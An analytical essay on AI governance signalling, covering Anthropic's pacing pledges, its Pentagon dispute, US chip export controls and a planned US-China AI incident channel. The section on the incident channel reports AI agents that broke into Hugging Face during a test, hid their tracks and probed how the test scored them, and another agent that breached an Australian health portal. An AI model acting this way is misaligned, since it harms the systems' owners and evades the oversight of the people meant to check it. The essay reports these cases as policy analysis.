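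The financial cost of the delay is also unclear. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its sales. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this may have had little to do with the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. The company will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one. Moving staff is a real sacrifice in a race. The 14-day wait is harder to assess because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

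Amodei describes his strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices can succeed commercially and so pushes others to adopt them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies often become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes others race too. He notes that Anthropic could set an example from second place. A rival unsure whether Anthropic is sincere would learn a lot from seeing it accept second place.

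### Letting outsiders in

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This pledge is potentially the most informative signal any developer has offered, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from such access. It also addresses OpenAI's complaint that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

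How much a rival can learn from an outside evaluation depends on its terms. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss may be reluctant to embarrass it, so one who can publish without permission is much more useful. Anthropic has already invited METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. The finding was awkward for a company that was asking everyone to slow down, but it was also good news for prospective shareholders, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would welcome a finding that hurt it commercially.

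Competition law may make it hard for developers to act together, even if they trust each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working on a common safety framework for several weeks by September, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Lawyers warned that coordination between the largest developers could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Amodei wanted the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought none was needed.

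### Why foreign states see a company's model as state power

Xiao's study found that Chinese military researchers connected AlphaGo with American state power in their writing, although the program could only play Go. DeepMind, a London-based subsidiary of Google, built AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported in 2017 that Chinese strategists saw in AlphaGo the potential of AI to help commanders make decisions in war.

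The military writers' inference was reasonable, although such writers have a professional interest in making foreign technology sound threatening and what they publish is not government policy. A company that can build a program to outplay any human at a game of strategy might build one to plan a military campaign, and its government might ask it to. CSET warns that a company's motives may differ from those of the state where it has its headquarters. A foreign planner can accept this and still worry, because the state may be able to overrule the company.

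Companies' own limits on military uses of AI have been weak safeguards. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after its employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company dropped the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024.

Developers also describe their technology as a source of national power. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the sensors would be as advanced as people had expected them to be around 2130. Missile submarines, Jervis's example of a stable deterrent, might then be easy to find. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, avoid forecasts, and leave open whether computing power will become a decisive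 resource for nations. A Chinese official could still take the paper as confirmation that American developers expect their products to affect the nuclear balance.

### The Pentagon contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

The links between America's leading AI developers and its armed forces became formal in July 2025, when the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The sums were small for these companies, but foreign planners now knew for certain that the developers worked for the American military.

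The contracts did not settle who would decide how the military used the models. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and threatened either to label it a risk to the military's supply chain or to compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry.

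Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a supply-chain designation made under a separate law.

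Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal because it put the company's government business at risk. A company that cared only about revenue would have signed, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the two exceptions would have done little to reassure China. The ban on surveillance covered only Americans, and Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable for them. He supported using Claude for foreign intelligence and military planning.

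By contrast, the dispute also showed that the American government would punish a developer for limiting military use and could quickly find another supplier. After February, foreign states had less reason to hope that American companies might restrain their government, and they had even less after the June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

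The accord is a weak signal between developers because any of them could sign it without giving up much. Six companies with very different attitudes to safety did, so a rival learns almost nothing about a company from its signature alone. Auditors could make the signal stronger if they publish their findings and companies cannot choose lenient ones. Foreign governments learn even less from the accord, because a company's internal controls do not limit what the American military does with the company's models.

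Congress was considering stronger measures. InfoCom describes a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators from both parties were also drafting a bill to let the commerce secretary test models before release. A law would bind the less careful American developers too, which would address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause pledge.

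### The race argument at home

Opponents of such laws often say the laws would hand China the lead. Trump and his adviser David Sacks have both given this reason for rejecting calls for a slowdown. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That March, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium said America would lose the race without it, but the Senate later removed it.

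The argument that regulation could shrink the American lead in AI is partly sound. Amodei, who wants more regulation, also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. His own legislative proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a new model to help build its successor. If China did not slow down, a single 90-day wait could use up half of a six-month lead. How much that matters depends on whether a lead of a few months could ever be decisive, which nobody knows.

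Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks the argument for deregulation persists mainly because it is useful to companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like a simple story. He says the argument depends on the claims that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that going faster makes the country safer. He disputes the lasting lead by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He disputes the safety claim by arguing that weaker oversight would make it easier for terrorists and hostile states to misuse AI.

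Abiri argues persuasively that speed alone will not keep the United States far ahead. But a narrow lead is also easier to lose, so a supporter of the race argument could cite the same numbers. Abiri's case that regulation can help innovation is weaker, because much of the research on the subject concerns environmental rules. Carmakers had decades to adapt to those rules, while an AI developer delayed by three months may fall behind its rivals.

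Companies that ask for regulation also face suspicion about their motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argues that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could protect their position by letting them write the rules for everyone else. OpenAI, which had warned about China in 2025, reportedly supported both safety bills by September 2026. It may have changed its mind after its own models caused trouble, or decided that it could accept rules that smaller rivals would find harder to meet. Companies can profit from either supporting or opposing regulation, so their interests are a poor guide to which position is right. It is more useful to ask whether a proposed rule would burden its sponsor, as Amodei's waiting period would burden Anthropic.

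Chinese officials can follow this debate too. An American politician who says the United States must dominate AI may only be trying to defeat a bill in Congress, but to them the statement is evidence of how the country intends to use its lead.

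## The US-China AI dialogue and chip controls, 2022-2026

Chinese and American officials each worry that the other government can direct its country's AI companies. Since October 2022 the United States has limited the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, including companies with only civilian customers. In 2026 the two governments began talks on AI risks and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. On 19 November their presidents discussed keeping AI under human control, and new American chip restrictions took effect the same day.

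### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful chips and equipment for making them. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, sets out the official reasons. The department said the Chinese military used supercomputers to help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China".

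Beijing had reason to doubt the rule's aim was so narrow. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A lead that large would hold back Chinese companies as well as the Chinese military.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for selling the most powerful chips to China |
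| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to ration chips across most of the world |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement that halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| July-August 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200, in return for 25% |
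| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in other countries to Chinese companies |

The United States expanded its chip controls partly because companies found ways around them. The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, kept nearly all the computing power, and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in 2023.

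Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that Chinese companies were responsible for much of that growth.

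According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips, gave China and other countries under American arms embargoes none, and capped the total for dozens of countries in between, including India and Poland. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

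The US government then allowed China to buy better chips than those it had just blocked. Officials argued that this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the sales weakened the original security argument, because a government that saw every advanced chip as a military danger would be unlikely to allow them in return for a share of the revenue.

### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

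On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump described it as a wake-up call.

The low cost alarmed people most. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, but that figure left out research and earlier experiments. The run used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1 was poor evidence that chip controls don't work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

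Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket able to reach the United States. R1 changed much less. It showed that Chinese developers were months rather than years behind, and it did not make American models any less useful. The main similarity was that many Americans reacted to each event by inferring a broad loss of leadership from one impressive achievement.

The effect of DeepSeek's R1 model on US policy is easy to overstate. The AI Diffusion Rule came out a week before R1. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their $500 billion data centre plan, the day after R1, too soon for it to be a response. R1 probably contributed to the April 2025 restriction on H20 chip sales to China, because members of Congress had cited it when they asked for one, but Trump reversed that decision within months. Supporters and opponents of chip controls mostly kept the views they already held. Supporters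 said R1 showed what China could do with good chips, and opponents said it showed that scarcity was making Chinese engineers more efficient.

### The rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to data centres in third countries. The stated purpose, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), was to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US national security. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed in foreign data centres. Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, because the department thinks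 smugglers are likely to use those countries.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do by the number of bits in each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The figures are compatible if the more advanced chips are a little over twice as powerful as the H100.

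This limit would slow a developer like DeepSeek rather than stop it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in just under two months, and the same run on 750 similar chips would take about five months. The limit would be a bigger obstacle to training current frontier models, which need far more computing power than V3 did.

Enforcement will be hard. A cluster of 750 H100s needs less than a megawatt, so researchers could easily miss it in satellite images. The Commerce Department must rely on data centre operators to find out who owns their customers. The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had said that providing computing power as a service was outside its export rules, and had backed a bill to change the law.

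China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2025) explains that China sees such controls as an attempt to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. Xiao also describes the rivalry as a security dilemma, which implies that American fears may be sincere.

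### Whether blurred uses drive the rivalry

Kot argues that rivalry over a technology grows stronger when outsiders cannot tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The difficulty of telling them apart depends partly on the technology, since the same chip can train a shopping assistant or simulate a warhead. Kot's main contribution is to argue that it also depends on the country that owns the technology. If a government can direct private companies, and civilian and military industries work closely together, a sale to a civilian company gives less assurance that the military will not benefit.

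If officials cannot tell civilian chip sales to China from military ones, the result could be a broad ban. Suppose that one in ten sales ends up helping China's military, that each civilian sale brings the United States 1 unit of benefit, and that each military sale does it 20 units of harm. Without screening, ten sales bring 9 units of benefit and 20 of harm, so a ban is better. If officials can block nine out of ten military sales without blocking civilian ones, the expected harm falls to 2 and trade is better. The two policies break even when officials can block 55% of military sales. But if each military sale did only 5 units of harm, trade would be worthwhile even without screening, so the choice also depends on beliefs about the military value of AI.

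The history of the controls partly supports Kot. From the 1990s, the United States generally approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would significantly help China's military. As China tied its companies more closely to its armed forces, Washington moved to restrictions on the whole country. The 2026 rule likewise depends on where a customer's parent company is based. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts, so officials seem to be more lenient when a use is clearly civilian.

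Kot's argument explains the design of the controls better than their timing. The United States went from blocking H20 sales in April 2025 to allowing H200 sales that December, although Chinese companies had not become more independent of the state. The caps on India and Poland also had more to do with keeping chips from China and preserving American leadership in AI than with either country's army. Kot warns that a single case cannot prove the theory, and that the contrast between a free-market America and a state-directed China may be false. By 2026 Chinese officials could make Kot's argument about the United States, where AI developers had Pentagon contracts and the government had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models.

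### From Lima to Shenzhen

While it tightened chip controls, the United States also looked for areas of agreement with China. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no result. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement gave little evidence of either country's intentions, because neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to AI and neither could inspect the other's command system. It still set a precedent, which Xiao cites as proof that the rivals can agree on matters of survival.

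Trump and Xi went a little further in Washington in September 2026, setting up regular talks on AI and agreeing to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, wherever the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

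Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he wanted to use them to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

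The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **September: name of the talks** | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
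| **September: next round** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Shenzhen: what the leaders said about AI** | Humans should always take part in military decisions, and AI should not take major military action by itself | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |
| **Shenzhen: source** | Bessent's television interview | Official statement |

The Chinese version is broader and makes no specific commitment about the military. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks what would count as human involvement. A commander might approve each strike, or approve a whole operation and leave the rest to software. When a reporter asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem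 Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

A promise to keep humans involved could be a real sacrifice, since a military that waits for human approval may be slower than one that does not. But no outsider can see whether a person made the decision or just approved the machine's choice. Chinese officials also had a reason to be sceptical, because nine months earlier the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to let its models run fully autonomous weapons.

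UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of AI talks. By the start of December, neither government appeared to have announced a result. The known follow-up was on farm trade, which officials discussed in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the AI talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

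### What the incident channel is for

The channel would let either government quickly tell the other when an AI system accidentally causes serious trouble. Incidents in 2026 showed a practical need for this. In July, during a test, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

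Suppose an agent had entered a Chinese health portal instead. Investigators in Beijing would have found an American model inside a government system, covering its tracks as a real spy would. Victims of an intrusion tend to assume the worst, as Ben Buchanan argued about ordinary hacking. China might have broken into American systems in response, and American officials unaware of the accident would have seen an unprovoked attack.

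Nuclear accidents posed a similar problem in the Cold War. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. But governments always knew who owned their warheads, whereas an AI agent can belong to a private company that has not noticed the agent is missing.

A government that had ordered an attack might warn the victim and call it an accident. A prompt warning is less likely to be a lie, because a spy agency wants to keep its access secret and would give up that secrecy by warning the victim before the victim had noticed. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that Washington would send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. A prompt warning would then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 89%.

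Silence would lower the estimate to 18%, so a channel that often failed to carry warnings could make things worse. That could easily happen. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the 11-13 July attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, the American government would have had nothing to report for a week, and Beijing might have taken its silence as a sign of guilt.

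### What the channel still lacks

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a company could keep an embarrassing accident secret, and its government would be unable to tell the other about it.

The governments also need a threshold for warnings. Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's threshold but might not involve the level of harm Chan described. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, but a high one would exclude the early, ambiguous break-ins that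 look most like spying.

The two sides can agree on a threshold only if they use the same words to mean the same things. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed a shared vocabulary of AI risks. This would help even with basic terms such as "incident". The minister of state security put threats to China's political system first in his list of AI dangers, so Beijing might regard a flood of AI-written rumours as an incident, while Washington would probably consider it free speech.

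Alerts also need someone to respond to them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements named no staff and no procedure for what happens after an alert. Even with existing hotlines, one side can refuse to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

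Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning has to include which systems the agent entered and how, but those details could reveal what an unreleased model can do or expose an unfixed flaw. The two governments could agree on a short first message that gives only the time, the affected network and a statement that the intrusion was unintended, and leave technical details for later. Even this limited message would help the victim decide whether to retaliate.

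### Talks and chip curbs in the same week

On 12 November, the state newspaper *China Daily* complained in *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) that Washington was urging cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China. Four days later, the Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the Treasury had helped draft the restrictions while its secretary, Bessent, was preparing the talks.

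An American government that only feared the Chinese military would want both the talks and the chip restrictions, because accidents and enemy weapons are separate dangers. A government that wanted lasting dominance would also want both, since talks about accidents would not slow its progress. Beijing can therefore infer little about American aims from the combination. The restrictions affect its view more than the talks do, because they immediately harm Chinese companies, while the talks have yet to produce anything.

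The timing may be weaker evidence still. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, blamed political pressure and power struggles in Washington for the rule, though he still called the policy containment.

If Beijing accepts this explanation, it has less reason to see the rule as a deliberate insult but more reason to doubt that Trump can control his own government's policy. Xi seems to have acted on both conclusions. He met Trump at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Beijing saw its relationship with the president as a way to prevent further controls.

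Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that neither has much reason to accept limits, because the United States leads in AI and does not want to give up its advantage, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks.

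McGuire is probably right about any agreement that would slow either country down. An incident channel would require much less of them, since each government would want to hear about an accident even from a rival it distrusts. An unrelated dispute could still disrupt it. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI talks over chip controls.
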